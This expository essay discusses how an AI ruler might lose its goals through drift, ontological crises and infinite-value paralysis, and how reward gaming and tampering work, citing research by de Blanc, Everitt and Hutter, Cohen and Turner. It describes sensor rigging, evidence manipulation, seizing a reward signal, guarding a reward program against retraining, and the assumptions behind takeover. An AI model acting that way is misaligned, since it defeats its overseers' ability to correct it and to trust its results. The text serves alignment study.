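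An institution that stops learning too early may never find out how to leave the Earth, where complex life has perhaps one or two billion years left. For most goals, the growth it gives up would matter long before then. Suppose the factory AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of drifting in each year that it keeps learning, and would last a million years if it stopped. If it values all future products equally, it can expect about a thousand years of production before it drifts if it keeps learning, compared with a million years if it stops. It should keep learning only if this would multiply its yearly output more than a thousandfold. Better factories on Earth might not raise output that much, but reaching even a small part of the Milky Way's hundred billion or so stars could. An ambitious ruler might therefore reasonably accept a risk of drift that a modest one would refuse.

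That calculation works only if the ruler knows its goal, knows roughly how fast that goal drifts and cares about the total. A trained AI that came to power may meet none of these conditions. Training rewards models for solving problems, and some might come to value discovery for its own sake. Such a ruler would see a ban on inquiry as a loss, not a safeguard. It would also have done some of its most unsettling learning on its way to power, when it met new situations faster than it ever would again, had rivals to beat and had little opportunity to store copies of itself or consult them. The goal it later chose to freeze might already have drifted from the one that made it seek power.

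## Goals that lose their meaning when the AI's picture of the world changes

An AI whose goal never changes could still become unable to tell what would satisfy it. A goal refers to things in the world, such as products or customers. The AI identifies those things through its ontology, the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. If it replaces that ontology with a better one, the new one may not contain the things its goal refers to. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

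He gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its ontology, temperature depends on how atoms move, so it can score any state of the world by the motion of the atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, and its new description of the world may not include them. Until the agent decides how to interpret its goal in the new terms, it can't tell which of two plans is better.

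Programmers could prevent this by making the AI's ontology permanent, but an agent that can't revise its picture of the world can't become very powerful. A ruling AI would probably have to revise its picture more than once, since it might rule for ten thousand years. *Ontology identification*, an essay on the same problem, points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century.

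### Goals about the agent's own inputs

Some goals keep their meaning however much the AI's understanding of physics changes. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that tries to maximise the numbers arriving in its reward channel. The channel still delivers numbers whatever AIXI comes to believe about atoms, because the possible inputs depend on the agent's wiring and not on its theories.

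A goal defined by the agent's sensor readings is no longer about the outside world. If de Blanc's agent only wanted its thermometer to show 20 degrees, it could heat the room or hold a match under the thermometer. De Blanc rejects defining goals this way because builders care about what an agent does to its surroundings, and any signal is only a stand-in for that.

Even this approach only partly avoids the problem over a long reign, because the set of possible inputs stays the same only as long as the sensors do, and an AI ruler would replace its sensors many times. If it swapped its thermometers for instruments that measure something else, it would face a small ontological crisis in deciding which new readings counted as 20 degrees.

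### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc wanted to keep goals about the world and translate them when the agent's ontology changes from $O_0$ to $O_1$. The utility function $U$ gives a number to each state of $O_0$, so De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that matches each state of $O_1$ to a state of $O_0$. The agent then values a new state by the utility of the old state it matches, which makes the translated utility function $U\circ\phi$. When the match is uncertain, $\phi$ gives each old state a probability, and the agent averages the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

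The agent has to find $\phi$ from the structure of the two models alone, since the names of the states carry no information. In de Blanc's setting, each model has a finite number of hidden states. When the agent takes an action $x$, the matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving to each new state, and the matrix $A$ gives the probabilities of each signal the agent then receives. Both models describe the same reality, so de Blanc expects them to resemble each other. If they had the same structure, $\phi$ should match them exactly.

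He also uses a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes as $\phi^{-1}$ although it needn't be an exact inverse. Together, the maps should let either model stand in for the other. If we translate a state of the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the result back, it should agree with the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same signals.

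Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a prediction falls short. If the true probabilities are $P(i)$ and the approximation gives $Q(i)$, it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log_2\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the approximation is perfect. When only one result can really happen, the formula reduces to $\log_2(1/q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the approximation gave to that result. A prediction that gave it one half costs 1 bit, a prediction that gave it 1 per cent costs about 6.6 bits, and a prediction that ruled it out costs infinitely many. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent then picks the two maps that minimise

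$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\|\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\|A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\|A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

### From four squares to five

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four squares have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

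The agent should probably still go to the right end. De Blanc allows a less plausible answer, that it might stop at the fourth square, one short of the end, because it had expected the corridor to end there.

His program started from random maps and kept making small changes that improved the total. The best map from ten runs gives every pair of a new and an old square a probability that the two correspond. Weighting the old utilities by these probabilities gives the new utilities in the last column:

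| New square | Old first | Old second | Old third | Old fourth | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent walks to the right end, as it should. The signals alone are enough to rule out stopping one square short. If $\phi$ matched the new fourth square to the old right end, the old model would predict that the agent sees the right end there, when it actually sees neither end. The map would then give the true signal a probability of zero, which carries an infinite penalty.

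The translation is much less accurate in the middle. If the agent steps right from the new third square, it moves to the fourth. Translating to the old model and back, however, gives only a 36 per cent chance of the fourth square, a 14 per cent chance that the agent hasn't moved, and a 50 per cent chance that it has reached the right end. This error is about 1.5 bits, but it doesn't affect the agent's choice because its goal concerns only the end.

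Other goals would translate less well. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the translated utilities would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the new middle square would be worth about half as much as the square the agent wanted. The translation produces this value, which nobody chose, because the middle square has no counterpart in the old corridor and fits two old squares equally well.

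### What the method leaves open

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large ontologies. If the old and new models had a million states each, $\phi$ alone would contain a trillion numbers. The method also requires both models to use the same actions, signals and time steps, and doesn't cover models in which quantities vary continuously. His program found several solutions that no small change could improve, so an AI that started from a different random point could settle on a different map and thus a different goal.

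Even a perfect map might translate a goal wrongly, because the search for $\phi$ doesn't use $U$. Suppose two states in the old model look the same and lead to the same observations, but the agent values only one of them. The method can't distinguish them. Turchin and Denkenberger's list of ways a well-meaning AI could fail includes a possible example, in which a ruling AI replaces people with copies that behave the same but feel nothing. If the AI's original goal was for people to feel happy, this could count as a success under a translation based only on predictions.

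### A machine that wants diamonds

The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The goal seems easy to define, since diamond consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification* describes a hypothetical case in which programmers know about atoms but not their parts. They build an AI that considers only universes of indivisible atoms, and tell it to count carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours.

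When this AI sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation it can form is that an enormous computer outside our universe, itself built of indivisible atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's camera. The AI then tries to increase the number of diamonds in the computer's universe. It is hard to guess what it would do to our universe in the attempt.

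An AI that accepted quantum physics but never translated its goal would behave in the same way. Let $p$ be the probability it still gives to universes of indivisible atoms, and suppose that it values all other universes equally because it finds no diamonds in any of them. The difference in expected utility between plans $a$ and $b$ is then

$$p\,\bigl(U_{\text{atomic}}(a)-U_{\text{atomic}}(b)\bigr).$$

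The size of $p$ doesn't affect which plan the AI chooses, so even if $p$ is one in a billion, the AI acts as if it were certain. A ruler in this condition would be as active and capable as before, but it would act for the sake of a world that it believes almost certainly doesn't exist.

The sensible response would be to decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and keep counting. *Ontology identification* calls this utility rebinding and reports that nobody had a formula for it. Even this simple case requires a new decision. Carbon-14 atoms form the same bonds as ordinary carbon atoms but are heavier because they have two more neutrons, and the old goal doesn't settle whether diamonds made of them count.

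If a ruling AI cares about people, how it redefines "person" could have grave consequences. A definition based on brain regions and mental abilities would also determine whether chimpanzees count as people, because their brains have similar parts but smaller frontal lobes. An AI that is unsure could ask its programmers, but its concept of a programmer might have broken down too, or the programmers might have died long ago.

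An AI's ontology may also change without new physics, because the AI finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds inside its own program. *Ontology identification* predicts that this kind of change will come much earlier than one caused by new physics. An AI that has conquered the world has therefore probably been through many small changes of ontology already and has some way of getting through them. This is reassuring about the next small change, but less so about a large one.

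### Carrying value over by default

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky recommends that if an agent values X, and X turns out to consist of Y, the agent should by default give Y the value it gave X. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and wanted the world to be warm whether or not they felt it. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. People could despair that there is no real warmth, only particles bumping into each other. Yudkowsky recommends that they instead conclude that warmth exists, consists of moving particles, and is as valuable as before.

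This works less well when one word covered several things. If people had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers, they would find that it has nothing to do with moving particles. They might then value the two kinds of heat separately, or stop caring about the peppers.

Yudkowsky offers his rule as advice, not a prediction. He concedes that an agent that stops caring about warmth is just as consistent as one that comes to value moving particles, so wanting to be consistent gives an agent no reason to prefer one over the other. He appeals instead to the confused intuitions of people who haven't settled the matter. A ruling AI might not share these intuitions. If it judges the future by its present goal, it has a strong reason to work out how to translate that goal before a crisis, but it can only do this for crises it foresees.

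### How people cope

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), the computer engineer Wei Dai asks how people cope when their picture of the world changes. He imagines a household robot that collects loose change. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, people and pets, and its goal is defined in terms of them. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The robot's utility function is written to take a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it crashes when the new model supplies something else.

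People learn physics without breaking down, but Dai doesn't think they have solved the problem. As far as he can tell, they keep their old model, in which they themselves, other people and lifeless matter are basic, and consult physics only when it helps with a particular prediction. They therefore never have to work out which movements of particles amount to pain. Dai calls this rather clever, but doubts it would still work in a future where people have countless copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

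A neural network that has learned from human writing might cope in the same way. It could govern with an everyday concept of "customer" and do particle physics with different concepts, without connecting the two. New physics would then pose little danger to its goals, though new kinds of customer would pose more.

One reader of Dai's essay argued that it is worse to learn that a thing doesn't exist than to learn that it isn't fundamental. An AI can still count carbon atoms after learning that they have parts. But if an AI whose goal was to save souls became convinced that there are none, it would have nothing to translate the goal into. Turchin and Denkenberger describe the opposite discovery, in which an AI comes to believe in an afterlife and kills people to send them to paradise. That AI can still apply its goal, but its new belief makes the goal deadly.

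### Concepts that different models share

An agent would need no special method to translate an old concept if its new model were certain to contain that concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when this is guaranteed. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains how the parts are connected using a hidden quantity, or latent. The two latents may be quite different, and Alice wants to be sure that hers can be calculated from Bob's.

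Her latent $\Lambda$ must satisfy mediation, meaning that once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$, and redundancy, meaning that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions natural. Their standard example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, you can work out the temperature of the whole from any sizeable portion, and once you know it, the exact state of one portion gives essentially no information about the state of another some distance away.

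They prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. If it is natural, she can read it off either part, so it is information that the two parts share. Bob's latent explains everything the parts have in common, so it must contain that information. Conversely, suppose Alice has the guarantee whatever latent Bob uses. Bob could use $X_1$ itself, because the two parts are independent once $X_1$ is known, so Alice's latent must follow from $X_1$ alone. He could equally use $X_2$, so her latent must also follow from $X_2$ alone, which means it satisfies the redundancy condition.

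The result also holds approximately. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this. The two batches nearly always agree. Given one batch's result, the uncertainty about the other's averages only 0.058 bits. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can then predict a batch's result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

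Suppose Alice is a ruling AI before a discovery and Bob is the same AI afterwards. The theorem then shows which goals are safest. De Blanc's first agent is safer if it describes its goal as temperature rather than as the movement of atoms, because any later theory that makes the same predictions about two portions of gas, and explains what they have in common, will contain the temperature in some form.

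The factory AI's concept of a sound product is less secure. A pump with a perfect casing may have a cracked shaft, so the AI can't tell from the casing alone whether the pump is sound, and the redundancy condition fails. The AI might do better to compare the pump's performance on two days. If a sound pump nearly always works and an unsound one nearly always fails, the AI can tell which it has from either day's performance. Whether a concept is natural therefore depends on which parts of the world the AI compares, and for some choices of parts no natural latent exists.

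The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell note that agents would still have to find out which words refer to which latents. But there is reason to think that translatable concepts are common. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already divide up the world much as adults do. Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that different neural networks represent the world in similar ways. If such concepts are common, a ruler's discoveries would leave most of its everyday concepts in place.

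*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, describes an agent whose hypotheses can disagree completely about what the physical world consists of, but all specify which computations the world carries out. A goal about computations would therefore keep its meaning under any new physics. A ruler that valued certain kinds of thought could define its goal this way, but it would be hard to do the same for a goal about pumps. In a later comment on the paper, one of the pair wrote that the strongest objection is an apparent conflict with human preferences. Roughly, the theory doesn't let an agent prefer that a computation never runs, and most people would prefer that nobody simulated a mind in agony.

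### Tivy's argument from success

An AI's picture of the world can change because it learns something, but in his Palladium essay, Tivy argues that a successful ruler would also change the world until its concepts no longer fitted. He sees any value system as a simplified model learned from the world as it was. Americans of the 18th century had a clear idea of liberty, he writes, but its own success has since made it ambiguous, futile or even harmful. People cope by letting their values change and hoping that the new ones suit the new conditions. An AI that is supposed to govern by fixed values can't do this, and rapid progress would strain its concepts far more. Tivy concludes that "value and identity stability are just impossible."

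How well this argument works depends on the goal. A ruler that turns whole planets into diamond doesn't change what a diamond is. But liberty concerns how people live together, and that changes when a society rebuilds itself around liberty. The factory AI falls somewhere in between, depending on what makes a pump sound. A pressure test stays the same however many pumps pass it. But if a sound pump is one that will serve a customer for twenty years, and the AI has got rid of the customers, it may have to decide what now counts as sound.

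Tivy's argument applies best to a caretaker's goals, which are the ones people would most want a ruler to have. One reader of Dai's essay considers a ruler, or a voter, who wants everyone's views to count equally. Once technology can copy minds, somebody could make a thousand copies of themselves and perhaps gain a thousand votes. A caretaker that made people rich and advanced enough to do this would undermine its own concept of a person.

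Tivy's conclusion that such a ruler must give up its values is less convincing. He reasons that a model too simple for the world will fail and have to change. That applies to the ruler's predictions but not to its goals, since an AI can correct its beliefs about pumps and still want them. Societies that keep outdated ideas may lose to their rivals, and their new generations never agreed to those ideas. A ruling AI has no rivals and may have no new generations, so it could keep applying an outdated concept for a very long time. A caretaker could also ban the copying of minds to keep its concept of a person clear, which would be a narrower measure than halting all inquiry. Tivy gives good reason to expect that a ruler with humane goals would have to keep interpreting them, and that some of its interpretations would be bad, but he doesn't show that no interpretation could last.

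### An infinite universe

Some beliefs leave a goal well defined but useless for choosing between plans. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI might halt because it concludes that the universe contains infinite value whatever it does. Suppose the factory AI wants as many sound products as possible to exist anywhere, and comes to believe that the universe is infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, note that an influential, though disputed, theory of the early universe implies that every local event has infinitely many near-duplicates elsewhere. If so, infinitely many distant factories make sound products, and the total is infinite whether the AI makes a billion more or none.

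If the AI gives even a one-in-a-million probability to the universe being infinite, the expected number of products is infinite, because one millionth of infinity plus a finite number is still infinite. Every plan therefore has the same expected total.

Tarsney and Wilkinson write about human ethics, where adding up welfare leads to the same problem, and they describe a principle that solves much of it. The principle takes the difference between two options at each place and adds up those differences, instead of comparing the options' totals. Suppose plan A yields 0, 1 and 1 products at three places, plan B yields 1, 0 and 0, and both yield 1 at each of infinitely many other places. Both totals are infinite, but the differences are −1, 1 and 1, followed by endless zeros, so A is better by 1. An agent that can affect only a finite part of the universe can therefore ignore the rest.

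The principle gives no answer if a choice affects infinitely many places and the sum depends on the order of addition. Suppose one option is better than another by 1 at infinitely many places and worse by 1 at infinitely many others. Adding one gain and one loss at a time keeps the running total near zero, while adding two gains for every loss makes it grow without limit. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes using hyperreal numbers, in which an infinite total plus one is larger than the total alone. Finite changes then affect the total, but rearranging infinitely many terms can still change the value. Space has no natural starting point that would fix the order, and according to the paper, the theory needs substantial further development before it could work in a physically realistic universe.

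A limit on utility would also let the AI keep choosing between plans. Suppose its utility rises towards 1 as the number of products grows but never exceeds 1. In an infinite universe, its utility is 1 whatever it does, so that possibility adds the same amount to every plan's expected utility. The AI then chooses as if the universe were finite. The same arithmetic misled the diamond maximiser, but it does no harm here, because the AI gets more products in a finite universe by making more.

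Infinite totals are also unlikely to make a ruling AI fail after it has taken power. Cosmologists already take infinite universes seriously, so an AI capable of conquering the world would have known of the possibility beforehand. If it had simply compared expected totals, it would have had no reason to prefer conquest to doing nothing. An AI that did take over must have had a limited or local goal, had a way of comparing infinities, or ignored the question. Only an AI that ignored the question would still be vulnerable to it after taking over.

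### The conclusion that all goals are arbitrary

Turchin and Denkenberger also imagine an AI whose reasoning leads it to abandon its goal. David Hume argued that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. From this, the AI could infer that nothing it observes can justify its goal, conclude that the goal is arbitrary, and halt. Turchin and Denkenberger use the term "philosophical landmines" for ideas that could stop an AI, trap it in a loop or make it dangerous. Their other examples include an AI that comes to doubt its own existence, and one that decides it lives in a simulation and tries to please the simulation's owners or to escape.

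Concluding that its goal is arbitrary would make no difference to the factory AI, because it ranks plans by how many products they lead to, and the conclusion doesn't change those numbers. The conclusion also wouldn't give the AI a reason to stop, since a preference for stopping would be just as arbitrary. It would affect the AI only if the AI also wanted its goals to have a justification.

Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI's goals are most at risk of losing their meaning if it can modify them. One example is an AI whose task is to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and then to do it. If it concluded that there is no answer, it would have nothing left to do. Dai takes this possibility seriously because evolution put human concepts together without much foresight, and people may not accept any way of translating them to a new picture of the world as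 principled. He thinks nihilism might then be the correct response.

Human experience suggests that a mind can recover from this. One reader of Dai's essay described two weeks of depression after losing the belief that the universe has meaning. The reader then decided that people care about things because of how they are built, and that this was good enough. A neural network trained on human writing will have processed both the argument and such replies long before it ruled anything. An idea that stopped it later would have to be one that people haven't thought of, and nobody can estimate the chance of that.

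### What a crisis would look like in a ruler

Consider a caretaker whose goal is to keep the factory's customers alive and well. An ontological crisis could end in four ways:

| Result | What happens to the goal | What the customers would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless translation | The AI learns how brains produce minds and still counts the same people as customers | Nothing |
| Distorted goal | The AI decides that a stored scan of a brain is a customer too, and easier to keep well | A sudden change of policy, which the AI carries out competently and can explain |
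| Paralysis | Every plan gets the same score, or none gets a score at all | Services stop, or continue under old orders that nobody updates |
| Fallback to a simpler goal | Only one part of the goal still distinguishes between plans, such as a satisfaction score | The AI stays busy but stops responding to their needs |

A distorted goal would be the hardest to correct. *Ontological crisis*, a wiki entry on the subject, warns that such changes could go undetected until something goes wrong. The AI might never notice a mistake, because it would judge its policy by the new reading of the goal. There might be no mistake to notice if the original goal didn't specify whether a scan counts as a customer.

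Paralysis could mean a crash, as with Dai's robot, whose utility function returns an error. If every plan instead gets the same score, the program still picks one, perhaps at random or perhaps the first on its list, so an arbitrary detail of its code could decide how the world is run. An AI that could no longer make sense of the world would be a threat if it ran the water supply, though the wiki entry's claim that it would pose none may be true of an AI in a laboratory. Restoring a backup would help only briefly, because the old version would crash again as soon as it learned the same physics, unless somebody kept that knowledge from it.

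The AI might fall back on a simpler goal if it had several. Suppose that 99.9 per cent of its utility depends on the customers' welfare and 0.1 per cent on keeping their satisfaction score high. While the AI can judge both, the score hardly affects its choices. If it no longer knows what welfare is and so rates every plan equally on welfare, the score alone determines which plan it prefers. The goals most likely to survive are those that depend least on any theory of the world, such as keeping high a score that it receives directly as a number.

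## How an AI comes to seize its own reward

An AI whose goal is a high score can raise the score by doing better work or by taking control of whatever produces it. The AI can come to have this goal without first losing its other goals. Engineers train many AI systems with a reward, so the factory AI may have had this goal ever since it ran a single factory.

### Gaming, tampering and goal rewriting

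Suppose a camera watches the production line, and a small program counts the defect-free products in the picture and sends the AI its reward. The AI could game this reward by making products the size of thimbles, which pass every check but are useless. It could tamper with the reward by putting a film of perfect products in front of the camera, or by editing the program so that it always sends the highest number. If the AI has a utility function that it can edit, it could also change that function to give every outcome the top score.

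When the AI games the reward, the camera and the program work as intended, but the engineers chose the wrong thing to count. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "tampering" only for interference with the process that produces the reward. The agent may interfere with the reward function, such as the counting program, or with the information the function receives, such as the camera's picture. Researchers often call this "wireheading", after 1954 experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. The rats soon pressed it so much that they forgot to eat and sleep.

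Africa and Ting (2026) point out in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that choosing a better reward can fix gaming, but addressing wireheading requires systems that can't control their own reward.

An AI that tampers still wants a high number, as it did before, while an AI that rewrites its goal changes what it wants. The theorem that a realistic agent keeps its goal therefore does not protect against tampering, because an agent whose goal is a high number can keep that goal indefinitely while fooling the camera every day. Goal rewriting attracts only an agent like the hedonistic one, which scores each moment by whatever goal it holds at the time.

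Strictly speaking, an AI that wanted a high number when it took over has succeeded if it then seizes control of that number, but anyone who needed its products would see no difference from failure.

### The delusion box

In 2011 the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving an agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter what its own senses report. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the idea into a formula. In their example, a referee watches an AI play chess. The referee looks at the true state of the world $s$ and awards an inner reward $\check r$, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The AI never sees this number directly. It receives

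$$r=d_s(\check r),$$

where $d_s$ describes what the AI's sensors do to the reward on the way in. Honest sensors pass it on unchanged. If the AI has rigged its sensors, $d_s$ might turn every inner reward into a 1.

A reward agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises the reward it expects to receive, while a utility agent maximises the expected value of the state itself:

$$\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\,u(s).$$

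Here $B$ stands for the agent's probabilities. Suppose honest play wins 80 per cent of games and loses the rest, which gives both agents an expected score of 0.6. Rigging the sensors and then losing is worth 1 to the reward agent and −1 to the utility agent. The utility agent's formula doesn't include the received reward $r$, so it gains nothing by faking the reward. Everitt and Hutter compare this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which only the reward agent would enter. The machine would give you the most pleasant delusions and make you useless to the real world.

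Somebody has to write down $u$ for a utility agent, which is hard for a goal like making people happy. It is even harder if the AI represents the world in a neural network that its designers can't read. Some researchers have therefore proposed value learners, which treat the reward as evidence about an initially unknown utility function.

A value learner can also cheat, by manipulating the evidence it learns from. Suppose the chess AI gives a probability of two thirds to the correct hypothesis, that losing is worth −1, and one third to the hypothesis that losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The AI could lose on purpose and set its sensors to report a reward of 1. That reward is impossible for a lost game under the correct hypothesis, so the AI would become certain that losing is worth 1. It predicts this change in its beliefs and values the plan at 1, so it prefers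 losing to the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to forbid any action after which the rewards the AI expects don't match its current beliefs about the utility function. With rigged sensors, the AI is certain to receive a reward of 1, but under its beliefs about the game that reward has only a one-third chance, so the rule forbids the rigging. Without the rigging, losing is worth $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$, so the AI prefers the neutral position.

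They tried this in a toy world of 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four kinds of sensor: honest, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The reward agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the rule limited the other agent to states with honest sensors.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, whereas a ruler would make choices for centuries. It also doesn't cover sensors that break by accident. But the weakness it addresses would matter a great deal in a ruler that learned people's wishes by watching or asking them, because it might find it easier to get people to ask for less than to give them what they wanted.

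### What a perfect gauge leaves open

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that measuring the right thing very accurately wouldn't prevent wireheading, because an agent can't tell from a reward what it is being rewarded for. The agent may conclude that its makers were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

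Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an AI as its reward. The AI has to learn from experience which actions raise the reward. Everything it has seen so far fits both the hypothesis that the reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera reads.

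The AI can test the two hypotheses by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, since the wiring delivers whatever the camera sees. Whenever the two hypotheses differ, the evidence favors the one about the signal, because the AI learns about its reward only through that signal.

Even an AI that finds the signal hypothesis unlikely may have good reason to run the test. Let $p$ be the probability it gives that hypothesis, $g$ the extra reward per step it could get by controlling the signal, $N$ the number of steps it cares about, and $c$ the cost of the test. Roughly, the test is worth running if

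$$p\,g\,N>c.$$

If $p$ is one in 1,000, $g$ is 0.4 and a million steps remain, the left side is 400, so the AI would accept a test that made it lose hundreds of steps of perfect reward. If it cares only about the next five steps, the left side is 0.002 and almost no test is worthwhile.

One of the interviewers asked whether the engineers could do the paper trick themselves during training and tell the AI that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that this only makes the signal hypothesis slightly longer. If the engineers press a button to cancel a reward, the AI can suppose that its reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Enough of these complications might make an AI dismiss the hypothesis from the start, and he would like people to investigate this.

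The full argument, which concludes that the AI would take over the world, rests on six assumptions. Cohen himself mentions most of the ways they could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail | In an AI that already rules |
|---|---|---|
| The AI forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | A system with one narrow task may do well without any | It meets new tasks all the time, so this probably holds |
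| It plans rationally and understands what a test is worth | Cohen has designed an agent that assumes the worst about anything new | Holds unless its makers chose a design like that |
| It has no strong initial bias against the signal hypothesis | For a chess program, "winning brings reward" is far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth | It has detailed knowledge of its own hardware, so the bias may be weak |
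| Testing is cheap | A short-sighted AI would lose too much of the time it cares about | Nobody is left to punish the experiment |
| An AI with many possible actions can probably find some way to take over | Engineers could seal the AI in a room with its operator and let it care only about rewards before the door opens | It has done so |
| A more capable agent usually beats a less capable one | Other AIs might defend people, though Cohen thinks a stronger AI could win them over by securing their rewards too | It has won |

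A takeover shows that the last two hold, so whether a ruler would seize its reward signal depends on the first four and on whether it still receives rewards. Many systems receive rewards only in training. If the factory AI's rewards stopped when the engineers installed it, it may have no signal to seize. Cohen expects such systems to be of limited use in some settings, because they can't use new rewards to learn what a new task requires.

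### Whether reward makes an AI want reward

The researcher Alex Turner rejects the idea that training an AI with reward will generally produce an AI that wants reward. In the kind of training he has in mind, reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led up to it. If the factory AI earns a reward for clearing a jammed machine, training strengthens its habits of noticing and clearing jams. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the reward, because those thoughts didn't help the AI earn it. An interviewer on the podcast Hear This Idea put this objection to Cohen.

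Suppose the AI already wants machines to run smoothly when it learns that its reward comes from a program it could edit. It can foresee that each reward it gave itself would strengthen the habit of editing the program, until it no longer cared about jams. So it leaves the program alone, for the same reason that a realistic agent keeps its goal. Many people similarly refuse a drug they expect to enjoy because they don't want to become someone who lives for it.

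Evolution offers a partial precedent. It selected people for leaving descendants, but few people organise their lives around having as many as possible. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and responds only to situations that have occurred. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. Engineers, however, can train an AI on simulated situations that have never occurred and correct it wherever its aims and the reward differ.

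Cohen's main reply uses the example of an AI that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it has to use the score during the first few attempts to work out what counts as success. Cohen thinks that an AI which treats the score as evidence of success and then pursues success is maximising reward, even if people describe it differently.

This doesn't quite answer Turner. The AI has to use the score to learn what winning is, but that doesn't mean it would prefer a false score to a real win. Someone who learns darts by watching the scoreboard doesn't usually want to tamper with it. Cohen would say that such a player has a strong bias towards one hypothesis about what the score means. He accepts that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" can describe the same machine. So he and Turner disagree about how often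 training produces that bias in a system that knows how its own scoring works.

Whether an AI comes to seek reward may depend on its algorithm. Turner's argument is about methods that adjust a network directly, and he grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as planning for the highest reward, would seize its signal. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online post that asks for proofs or experiments on the question, the writer Gwern counters that a broad range of algorithms do aim at reward. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because a language model reads about reward before anyone trains it with one, and training may strengthen thoughts about reward that it already has. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce reward-seeking.

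Even an AI of the kind Turner describes might take over the reward program so that no one could use it to retrain the AI. It would then guard the program without caring how much reward it gave.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Engineers might also remove the AI's incentive to tamper with its reward function. An ordinary reward agent plans around the reward its function will give at each future step, even if the agent has altered the function by then. Everitt and colleagues examine a design, first proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber for his Gödel machine, in which the agent scores every possible future with its current reward function, as the realistic and ignorant agents do with their utility functions. Rewards from an altered function then add nothing to the score, because the agent doesn't use that function when it plans.

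Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The grid also has two switches that decide whether rocks and diamonds earn or lose points.

An ordinary reward agent does best by setting both switches to earn points and collecting everything. A realistic agent stays away from both the user and the switches and collects rocks. An ignorant agent doesn't expect a change to affect its later choices, so it doesn't try to avoid the user. It gets corrected on the way and collects diamonds.

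For a ruling AI, the design would therefore replace one danger with another. The realistic version won't tamper with its reward function, but it will fill the world with rocks if that function rewards rocks when the AI takes over. The other version accepts correction, which helps only while someone is there to correct it.

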